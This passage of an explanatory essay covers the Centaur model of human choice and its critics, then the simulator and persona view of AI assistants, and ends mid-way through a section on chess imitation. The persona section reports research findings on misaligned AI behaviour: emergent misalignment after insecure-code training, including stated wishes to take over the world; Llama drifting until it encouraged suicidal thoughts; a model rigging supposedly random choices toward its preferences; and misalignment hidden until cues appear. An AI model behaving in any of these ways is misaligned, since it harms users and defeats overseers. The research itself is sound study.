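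a × value + b × (1 if the person just chose it) + c × (times chosen so far)

The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Here is an example from game 2 with invented settings. If values start at 50 and move halfway toward each payoff, J ends at 75 and R at 55.5. With a = 0.1 and the other two settings at zero, the model gives R a probability of 12%, for an error of 2.08. If c is −1.5, J's score drops by 4.5 for its three plays and R's by 1.5 for its one. The probability of R rises to 74%, and the error falls to 0.30. The negative c works as a bonus for information, which is useful when there are more choices to come.

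### How well Centaur predicted

The table gives errors for Centaur, for Llama without the extra training, and for an established model of each task. The last three rows cover experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Established model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments, new participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Choosing between gambles | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 (prospect theory) |
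| Money now or more later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 (value shrinks with delay) |
| Two-step task | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 (model-based and model-free values) |
| Horizon task | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 (learned values) |
| Two-step task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 (model-based and model-free values) |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 (learned values) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Prospect theory is a variant of expected utility in which people weigh losses differently from gains and distort probabilities. In the first row, Centaur's average error means that it typically assigned a 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the established models and 56% for Llama. Both versions of the paper report one exception to Centaur's lead over the established models, but the full results in the 2024 version show two among 32 tasks (the horizon task and a grammar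 test).

The comparison favored Centaur more than it appears to. Psychologists usually fit the established models to each person, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants in an experiment. A cautious gambler and a reckless one therefore got the same prospect-theory parameters, while Centaur could infer each person's habits from their earlier choices in the same session.

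Binz and colleagues tested how much Centaur relied on a participant's earlier choices in two of the experiments, one with gambles and one with choices between money now and money later. When Centaur had to predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones, it only matched the established models, so its advantage on these two tasks came from the participant's own record. A defender of utility could interpret that record as evidence of a person's stable preferences, while Leibo and colleagues could interpret it as evidence of what kind of person is choosing.

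The unfamiliar experiments varied in how new they were. The first replaced the two-step task's spaceships with magic carpets but kept its structure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging a model like this requires examining its training data carefully, and here the data contained the same task with a different story. The second added a third slot machine to the horizon task. The established model did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10, but its settings came from the version with two machines. The logic problems were furthest from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all studies of logical reasoning from Psych-101. They also tested six more kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in each, although the difference on one could have been due to chance.

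Later work suggests that training on choices helps less with new experiments than these results imply. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur. All 14 models beat the best model not trained on choices on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones.

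Oh and Gobet started from base models, partly because Binz and others found in a 2026 study that post-training makes language models behave less like people. If reward and instruction training have this effect, a modern assistant is a worse stand-in for Alice than its base model.

### Past choices as a shortcut

Several critics asked whether Centaur uses information about the task at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested it on the task description and the record of past choices separately. Centaur still beat established models on some tasks when it saw only past choices, but did worse than those models on others when it saw only the task description.

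Liu and Ding (2025) went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They made three changes to the text:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the established models on all four tasks.
- With everything removed except the choices, it beat them on two.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to output J every time, it again beat them on all four.

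Centaur predicted choices better from the original text than from any altered version, so it did use some of what Liu and Ding removed. They conclude from the third test that it doesn't truly understand instructions. But the people in the transcripts never received the order to press J, and their recorded choices showed them pressing other keys. Someone asked to predict their next choices would be right to ignore the order. The result would count against Centaur if it were supposed to obey instructions, but it was trained to predict participants' choices.

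Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut more widely, with eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change to the text:

share kept = (log k − error after the change) / (log k − original error)

Here k is the number of options. If a model's error on a two-option task rises from 0.44 to 0.57, it keeps 0.12/0.25, or about half, of its advantage. A negative share means the model does worse than guessing.

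| Text given to the model | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Payoffs and objects made vague ("some points", "a shape") | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The models predicted choices well without the instructions, but not without the record of what participants saw and won. Past choices alone were enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied, though not on average across the 27 experiments. Relying on past choices is therefore a shortcut that works in some tasks, but it doesn't explain most of the models' success.

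The negative shares need careful interpretation because these models had trained only on complete transcripts, and vague ones may have distorted their predictions. A model trained on vague transcripts might predict fairly well from past choices alone. The experiment shows which information these models relied on, but not how predictable people would be without it.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carries no information, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in a task where each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer.

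### Choosing without a human record

In all these tests, Centaur saw a person's real choices up to that point and predicted only the next one. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, Alice's predictions have to produce her actions, with no record of a real Alice to correct them. A closer test of the theory is to have Centaur make every choice itself and add each one to the text.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model can predict a person's choices accurately but fail to behave like that person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose a person plays one slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays another for 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if the same rule plays the game, it never switches machines.

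Centaur played a game of this kind in which one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. It adapted only weakly. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that had been better at first, and in others it seemed to choose at random. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions predicted human choices less accurately than Centaur, but it switched machines in a more human way.

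The two groups disagree about the horizon task. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and sought information to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect the task was designed to measure, which is the change in people's behavior when they have six free choices instead of one. The second result is more informative, because players can earn similar scores while making choices in different ways.

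Centaur also did poorly on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Participants have to work out a hidden rule, such as sorting by color, and notice when it changes. Centaur kept following old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

### 256 digits and one millisecond

A model of human choice should also fail where people fail. Psych-101 includes a memory task in which participants repeat lists of digits, and Centaur predicted their answers better than the established model did. But when Bowers (2025) made the lists longer, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, while most people can repeat only about seven.

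Binz and colleagues had also used Centaur to predict response times. People take longer when a choice is more uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for their response times better than Llama's or that of the established models. But Bowers found that Centaur could answer accurately in one millisecond when asked to, which no person can do. A network can learn from transcripts which choices people make slowly without having a mechanism that slows its own choices.

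These tests show that Centaur's memory differs from human memory, which matters when using it to simulate participants. They are weaker evidence against the general idea of pattern completion. In the model of Leibo and colleagues, Alice's actions depend on which memories she retrieves, and a designer could limit how much she retrieves. Nobody gave Centaur such a limit, and its training did not produce one.

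### From predicting choices to explaining them

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that even a model with human limits might teach psychologists little, because predicting behavior is different from explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could model almost any data, including data that people did not produce.

Owen Hughes of Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's study but had received no response when his article came out. The Nature paper presents Centaur as a step toward a theory and leaves the theory itself to later work. The developers also plan to study the computations inside the model, according to the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organization.

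Their paper gives an example of how a predictor can help explain choices. Participants chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to generate a possible rule from the transcripts: choose the product with more positive ratings, and break ties by following the best expert. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it.

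So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first score counts all four experts equally, and the second gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two worst like product B. If the second score counts for 80%, A gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, and B gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.7, so A wins. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7.

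A short formula that scores each option and favors the one with the higher score matched a network with 70 billion weights. As in any softmax choice rule, the scores could be values or the logarithms of learned probabilities.

Namazova and colleagues' slot-machine game shows even more clearly how little we can learn about the way choices are made by predicting them. The researchers programmed a simulated player to estimate each machine's value and update the estimate after every payoff, so we know that values produced its choices. Centaur predicted those choices from text better than Llama did, but it could also have predicted a player who only followed habit. Centaur's success in predicting people's choices shows that these choices depend on context in regular ways, as they would under both accounts.

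To separate the accounts, researchers would have to change how much a person values an option without changing the tendency to choose it, and also change the tendency without changing the value. Suppose a participant has played two machines equally often and won equally on both. In one condition, researchers would raise the brain's estimate of what machine J pays while keeping the instructions, payoffs and past choices the same. In the other, they would strengthen the tendency to press J without changing the estimate, much as Greenstreet and colleagues did when they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum in mice.

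If only the first change makes the participant choose J more often, value explains the choice better than likelihood does. The effect should then disappear when the participant no longer wants what the machine pays, which would help rule out a shift of attention as the cause. If only the second change works, likelihood explains the choice better. If both work, people combine habit and value. A model like Centaur could supply the advance predictions needed for a fair test.

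## The Assistant as a character: language models as simulators

Centaur predicted real people's choices using their earlier choices in its context. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, the network has no real adviser to predict. On the simulator view, it instead predicts a character, usually called the Assistant. Developers describe this character and train the network to play it, and the chatbot's reply is what the Assistant would probably say. The network itself is only the process that continues the text. It can write lines for both a thief and the detective chasing him, so we shouldn't assume that it shares either character's goals.

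If this view is right, chatbots work much as Leibo and colleagues think people do, by predicting what a certain kind of individual would do in a given situation. Researchers can test the idea more directly in chatbots than in people, because they can retrain a network, record its internal activity and change the character it plays.

### How a network works out who is writing

Text contains clues about its author, and a network that uses these clues predicts the rest of the text better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes but doesn't state the author's type.

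Suppose the two sets are equally large and share no statements. If an article opens with a statement from set A, an A-type author is twice as likely to have written it as an O-type author, because O-type authors take half of their statements from set B. After five such statements in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author is A-type, which is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. To predict the sixth statement well, a network has to do something equivalent to this calculation.

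Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity near the start of a new article. When Andreas set that activity to its average for A-type articles, the network generated text like an A-type author's 89% of the time. The articles it generates contradict one another, so the network as a whole has no consistent beliefs. Andreas concludes that beliefs belong to whichever author the network is modeling at the time.

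Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activity of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that neuron at a high or low value.

### Twenty questions with no object in mind

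Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They use "simulator" for the network together with the program that samples from it, and "simulacra" for the characters it produces. They compare a chatbot to an improv performer who finds out who the character is as the scene goes on, rather than to an actor who has studied one part in advance.

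They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot can answer the questions without ever choosing an object. Suppose that, partway through a game, the answers so far give a whale a probability of 50%, an elephant 30% and an oak 20%. The guesser asks whether the object is alive and can move around. The network gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the program draws "yes". That rules out the oak, so the whale rises to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and the elephant to 37.5%.

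Now the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names a whale. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot will name an elephant more than a third of the time. A person who had thought of a whale at the start would name a whale every time.

A character can remain undetermined in the same way. A polite first reply fits both a sincere helper and a villain who has not yet shown his intentions, and later text makes one of them more likely. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues point out that novels and films are full of rejected lovers and rogue AIs, so the right conversation can lead a network to play one. In their view, such behavior doesn't reveal the network's true self, because it has none.

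They discuss base models, which post-training has not yet narrowed to one main character. They also note that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes, as today's reasoning models can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that such networks are predictors and not imitators.

### Training as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extend the simulator view to finished assistants. They propose that a network learns to simulate many personas as it learns to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

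We can write this as an update by Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) = P(character) × P(answer | character) / P(answer)

Suppose developers train a network to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The example below uses invented numbers and considers three kinds of Assistant.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
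|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 95% | 1% | 39% | 2% |
| Careless programmer | 4% | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 20% | 49% |

After two examples, the probability that the character is malicious has risen from 1% to 49%, although the examples contain only code. A malicious character would also give harmful advice about medicine or marriage, so the harm should spread to subjects that the training did not cover.

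If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters might write it 90% of the time. The update then multiplies every row by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children. If parents praise a child for bullying, the child learns to bully, but if they praise the child for playing a bully in a school play, the child learns to act.

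The calculation is a simplification. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and no one has shown that the result matches Bayes' rule exactly. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only updates a prediction in this way.

### What insecure code did to other answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and others trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The model then gave harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way even expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

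The controls fit the persona selection model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. So the same kind of code had different effects depending on what it implied about its author.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehavior than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because a subtle mistake looks like deceit while an obvious one could be a joke. As Marks and colleagues describe, the same research found a pattern of internal activity that researchers could turn up to strengthen the misbehavior or down to suppress it. This pattern also appears when the network processes quotations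 from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have drawn on a kind of character the network had already learned.

A skeptic could object that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. If we lower the malicious programmer's rate in the table to the careless one's 25%, malice reaches only 19% after two examples, but that is still far more than 1%, so some extra harm should appear. The objection does expose a weakness, because if the language model had stayed harmless, a defender of the persona selection model could have said that the careless programmer was the likelier explanation. To make a real prediction, researchers would have to estimate beforehand how strongly each kind of answer suggests each kind of character.

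Another experiment leaves less room for such flexibility. Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Old-fashioned bird names are good evidence of little except that the writer lived at that time.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with larger and newer models. On eight open-ended questions, with 30 answers to each, scores for good behavior fell in all four model families. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide misalignment until the context resembles the training data, so harmless answers to open-ended questions don't prove that the problem is gone. For example, GPT-4o gave harmful answers more often when the prompt included a coding template. The simulator view can explain this, because a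 context that looks like the insecure-code examples makes the character who wrote them more likely.

### Where the Assistant lies among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role and averaged its internal activity over them. Each average is a long list of numbers, so we can picture a role as a point in a space with many dimensions.

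They then looked for the directions in which the roles differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastic figures at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. The Assistant lay almost at the second end, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the difference between two averages:

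axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

Adding a multiple of this difference to the network's activity makes it behave more like the Assistant, and subtracting a multiple makes it more likely to take on another identity. After a small subtraction, models that had been offering legal advice as an AI tended to identify fully as a lawyer. After a larger one, they often adopted a mystical, theatrical style.

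The base version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions of difference between characters, so post-training apparently did not create them. This is good evidence that the Assistant is one position in a space of characters that the network learned from text. But Lu and colleagues measured the base model's activity on answers generated by the finished model. The result therefore shows that the base model distinguishes these characters, but doesn't show that it would play them equally well.

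The model can also leave the Assistant's position during a conversation. Requests for code or instructions kept it there, while emotional confessions and questions about its own nature moved it away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged thoughts of suicide. Keeping its activity within the normal range along the axis mitigated this. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. The directions they found account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity in ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

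### Learning from people in stories

In the persona selection model, each training answer is something the Assistant did. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested what happens when the training text describes other people. It trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone.

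After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of chats in which the user insulted it, and in none of the chats with polite users. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the chats with insults. None of the stories contained an AI, and the situations in the chats were new.

Preferences carried over as well. In another set of stories, the helpers always gave good spreadsheet advice, but their posture and gestures hinted that they enjoyed or disliked the work. The researchers then asked the model Kimi K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone.

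| Training | Chose the spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Stories with no hint of a preference | 43% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% |

This is close to what Leibo and colleagues claim about human tastes. The training did not reward the model for choosing spreadsheets or include examples of that choice. The model learned from descriptions of other people, and what it learned changed its own answer.

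The model also copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The trained Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of chats and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. Instructing the model to be dismissive reversed this preference. The Assistant also copied characters who owned a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university more often (50%) than otherwise identical characters with one from a less prestigious university (22%).

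*Story Imprinting* argues that these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about someone else is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and probably no character in the original training text talks about bees whenever someone tells it not to do something. The paper suggests that the network instead matches patterns in its internal states. If its state during a chat resembles its state at some point in a story, it continues the chat much as the story continued.

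This explanation is similar to case-based decision theory, except that the network copies what people did in similar cases whether or not it turned out well. It is also compatible with a looser version of the persona selection model, in which the network learns what helpful people do and treats the Assistant as one of them. The two explanations differ on whether the network must first settle on a coherent character, and the results with bees suggest that it doesn't have to. In a base model, these effects were much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary training text, so the effects may matter less in the training of commercial models.

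### The user's coin

If a network only predicts, the Assistant's preferences should affect only what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message written in the user's voice. If a coin lands heads, the user asks for the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice. If it lands tails, the user asks for a program that works out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The user then flips the coin, and the text ends just before the result.

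Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued this text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues also tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids, once with heads assigned to the preferred task and once with tails. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the side assigned to the preferred task. Its base model usually gave each side a probability close to 50%, which is the accurate prediction for a coin flip.

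The bias seems to follow the Assistant's preferences rather than beliefs about users that the model learned in post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives two reasons for this. First, post-training normally counts only errors in the Assistant's words, so the network gets no direct training in what users say. Second, in models trained to give harmful answers to ordinary requests, the bias shrank or even switched to the harmful task. The users in that training were still making ordinary requests, so learned beliefs about users probably don't explain the change.

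When the Assistant itself is speaking, preferences also affect choices that are supposed to be random. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to pick leisure activities at random, and they more often picked those they had rated highly. When they could use a clock as a source of random numbers, they often read the time and then made up a rule that gave the activity they preferred. The correlation between ratings and picks was 0.53 with the clock and 0.14 with a tool that flipped a fair coin.

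These results count against the strictest simulator view, in which a finished assistant is still purely a predictor, because something like value changed a prediction that should have depended only on the coin. They don't show whether the network has preferences of its own or whether the Assistant's habits have spread to text that the Assistant isn't supposed to write.

### How far a character will go

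*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a character's behavior comes from the role and how much from the model playing it. The researchers stopped 40 recent stories and scripts a little past the middle, and six models played the characters from there, with no one directing the plot. At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers recorded what the model did when given the facts of the situation without the character's personality and goals.

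The replays tended to stall. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin. In the replays by all six models, she neither accepted nor refused it. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. Part of this difference may come from the setup, because a human author plans an ending, and people improvising without a director might also stall.

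Comparing individual decisions avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues used only the 2,824 decisions by characters who could still answer questions about themselves correctly. In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model acted in a way that suited the character even without the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the strength of the action to suit the character in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model.

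A language model judged how forceful an action each persona called for, using a five-step scale that runs from giving way to resorting to force, theft or deception. The next table compares these judgments with what the characters did. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Persona called for | Share of decisions | Character did this | Something weaker | Something stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
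| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross a line | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. The 20% in the bottom row is consistent with this, but a character who should cross a line can only err by doing less, because that is the strongest action on the scale. Characters who should have yielded did something stronger 33% of the time. The table as a whole therefore suggests a pull toward the middle of the scale more than an upper limit. Better evidence of caution is that the models without personas chose a weaker action than the persona called for in about one decision in six, and a stronger one in one in ten.

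The models did respond to their roles. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier identified which of 43 personas had written a post 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters built on a single model and found that their tone and humor differed sharply, while the core of their advice stayed the same. A persona seems to affect how a model speaks more than what it decides. Zhang and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so we don't know whether a base model would play a thief more faithfully.

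### Do any goals lie outside the character?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers to this question. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue alien goals. The coin-flip result would come from the Assistant's traits leaking into other text on the first view, and from the network itself having come to share the Assistant's preferences on the second.

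Three other views lie between these extremes or beside them:

- **A router.** The network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and training can give that mechanism a goal. If developers reward long conversations, for example, the network might keep switching characters until one holds the user's attention, though none of the characters wants this.
- **An actor.** Another humanlike character is playing the Assistant and may distort the part for its own purposes.
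- **A narrative.** The network is continuing a story about the Assistant, and the story may call for a helpful AI to become corrupt even though the Assistant has no such plan. A story that tends to go the Assistant's way would also explain the coin flips.

The router could mislead people without any character lying. Suppose a network can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could play the first character and have it lie, or the router could switch to the second, who really doesn't know. A lie detector that looks for the internal activity of lying characters might catch the first method but miss the second.

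Evidence from outside chats counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file, with no sign of pursuing a goal. But Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given a list of instructions for making anthrax to continue, even though the text contained no user and no Assistant. Post-training has therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

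Goals can arise without characters. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might still rely on characters. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and adapting an existing character satisfies the training more easily than building a new source of goals. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

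Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, which gives a network more opportunity to learn something new. They are less sure whether the second will weaken. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not test by measurement, that the persona selection model still predicted behavior as well as before.

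Longer training could also change the Assistant gradually without replacing it. If rewards for finished tasks taught it that small lies don't count as dishonest, it might still call itself honest but no longer resemble any honest person in the training text. It would then be hard to say whether the new goals belonged to the character or to the network. Researchers could track this process by repeating the coin-flip test on copies of one model saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning. If the bias grew while the Assistant's stated preferences stayed the same, preferences would be spreading beyond the character.

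### What a person has that the Assistant lacks

In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, Alice asks what a person like her would do, then acts and lives with the result herself. A language model can answer the same question for anyone. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether we should regard the network, a single conversation or the persona as the mind, if there is one. The question hardly arises for Alice, because all her roles share one body. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that models can recognize their own writing only after post-training, and argues that any "self" they have is the Assistant. That makes the Assistant more than one role among many, though a prompt can still replace it.

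The Assistant has a body only in its text. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These are natural continuations for a network that learned mostly from human writing, but no hunger or cold corresponds to them. Alice's hunger enters her workspace because she hasn't eaten, and it returns no matter how she describes herself. The nearest equivalent in a model is the reward in post-training, which also favors some results over others, but it stops shaping the weights when training ends, whereas hunger recurs throughout life.

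It is easier to find a counterpart for Alice's memory. Within one conversation, the context serves as both her workspace and her memory. The developers' written instructions act as explicit norms, and habits trained into the weights act as implicit ones. After the conversation, the Assistant keeps only what the software saves. If Alice plays a ghost at a party, she still has a job, a family and years of memories to remind her who she is. A model without such reminders may drift more easily from its usual character during a long, emotional conversation, as Llama did. Researchers could test this by giving a model a record of its past conversations as the Assistant and measuring whether it drifts less along the Assistant axis.

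Each new Assistant learns partly from what people wrote about earlier chatbots, because that text enters its training data. Marks and colleagues worry that it also learns from fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, and they recommend adding stories about AIs that behave well to the training data. If *Story Imprinting* is right, stories about humans who resemble the Assistant could influence it too.

Approval and disapproval affect the Assistant in two ways. During post-training, people or other models judge its answers, and training on these judgments changes its weights. During a conversation, a user's reproach only adds text to the context, as a sanction does for Alice. Kimi K2.6 sometimes withdrew safe advice after a user insulted it, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of the advice. Alice might also give in, but her friends would remember, and this would affect their later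 approval or disapproval. By contrast, most of the Assistant's users never learn what it told anyone else.

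## A chess model that outplayed the players it imitated

Alice and the Assistant both act by predicting what a certain kind of individual would do, so we might expect them to choose only as well as such individuals do. Training makes a language model's predictions match human text as closely as possible, including its mistakes, so we would expect a model trained on mediocre chess games to play mediocre chess.

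Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, built a mathematical model in which an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. For example, it can average out the noise in people's answers, or answer each question as the people who usually write about that subject would. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, named this outcome transcendence, proved that one kind of imitator can't achieve it, and trained chess models that achieved it.

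### A definition and a limit

Suppose k people give answers y in situations x. In chess, x is the game so far and y is the next move. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that person i gives answer y, and let r(x,y) measure how good the answer is. Person i's score, R(fᵢ), is the average of r over their answers in a set of test situations. A model f̂ that learned to imitate these people achieves transcendence if it scores higher than the best of them:

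R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The training program never sees r, which serves only to compare the model with its sources.

Zhang and colleagues start with an ideal model that has unlimited data, and assume that everyone answers every situation equally often. If this model samples from its predictions at a temperature of 1, it can't achieve transcendence. The proof has three steps:

1. The training error is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, which are the average of the people's probabilities: f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).
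2. A score weights each answer's quality by its probability, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores: R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ).
3. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so R(f̂) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time. It plays like someone who picks one of the three at random before every move and copies that player.

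### How a low temperature acts as a vote

Lowering the sampling temperature can change this result. Suppose three players each find the right move 40% of the time, and each makes a different error the other 60% of the time. In their combined games, the right move appears 40% of the time and each error 20%. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most probable move, so it is always right.

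If all three players make the same error, that error has a probability of 60%, and the model is always wrong. If only two share an error, that error and the right move each have a probability of 40%. The table shows how often the model plays the right move in each case. To get these figures, we raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature (τ) | Three different errors | Two players share an error | All three share an error |
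|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 48% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the players, although the right move can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any single wrong move. They prove that a model achieves transcendence at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most probable answer would beat the best person it imitated.

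The vote in the first column works only because the model learned from all three players. Each player's own most probable move is an error, so a low-temperature imitation of any one of them would always be wrong.

A model can outperform even a single person it imitates if that person's errors are scattered. Suppose a chess player makes the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 30 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6/30 = 42%, and every other move has a probability of 2%. A model that imitates this player at low temperature almost always makes the best move. A similar effect may explain why Goldberg's formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated.

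### The chess experiment

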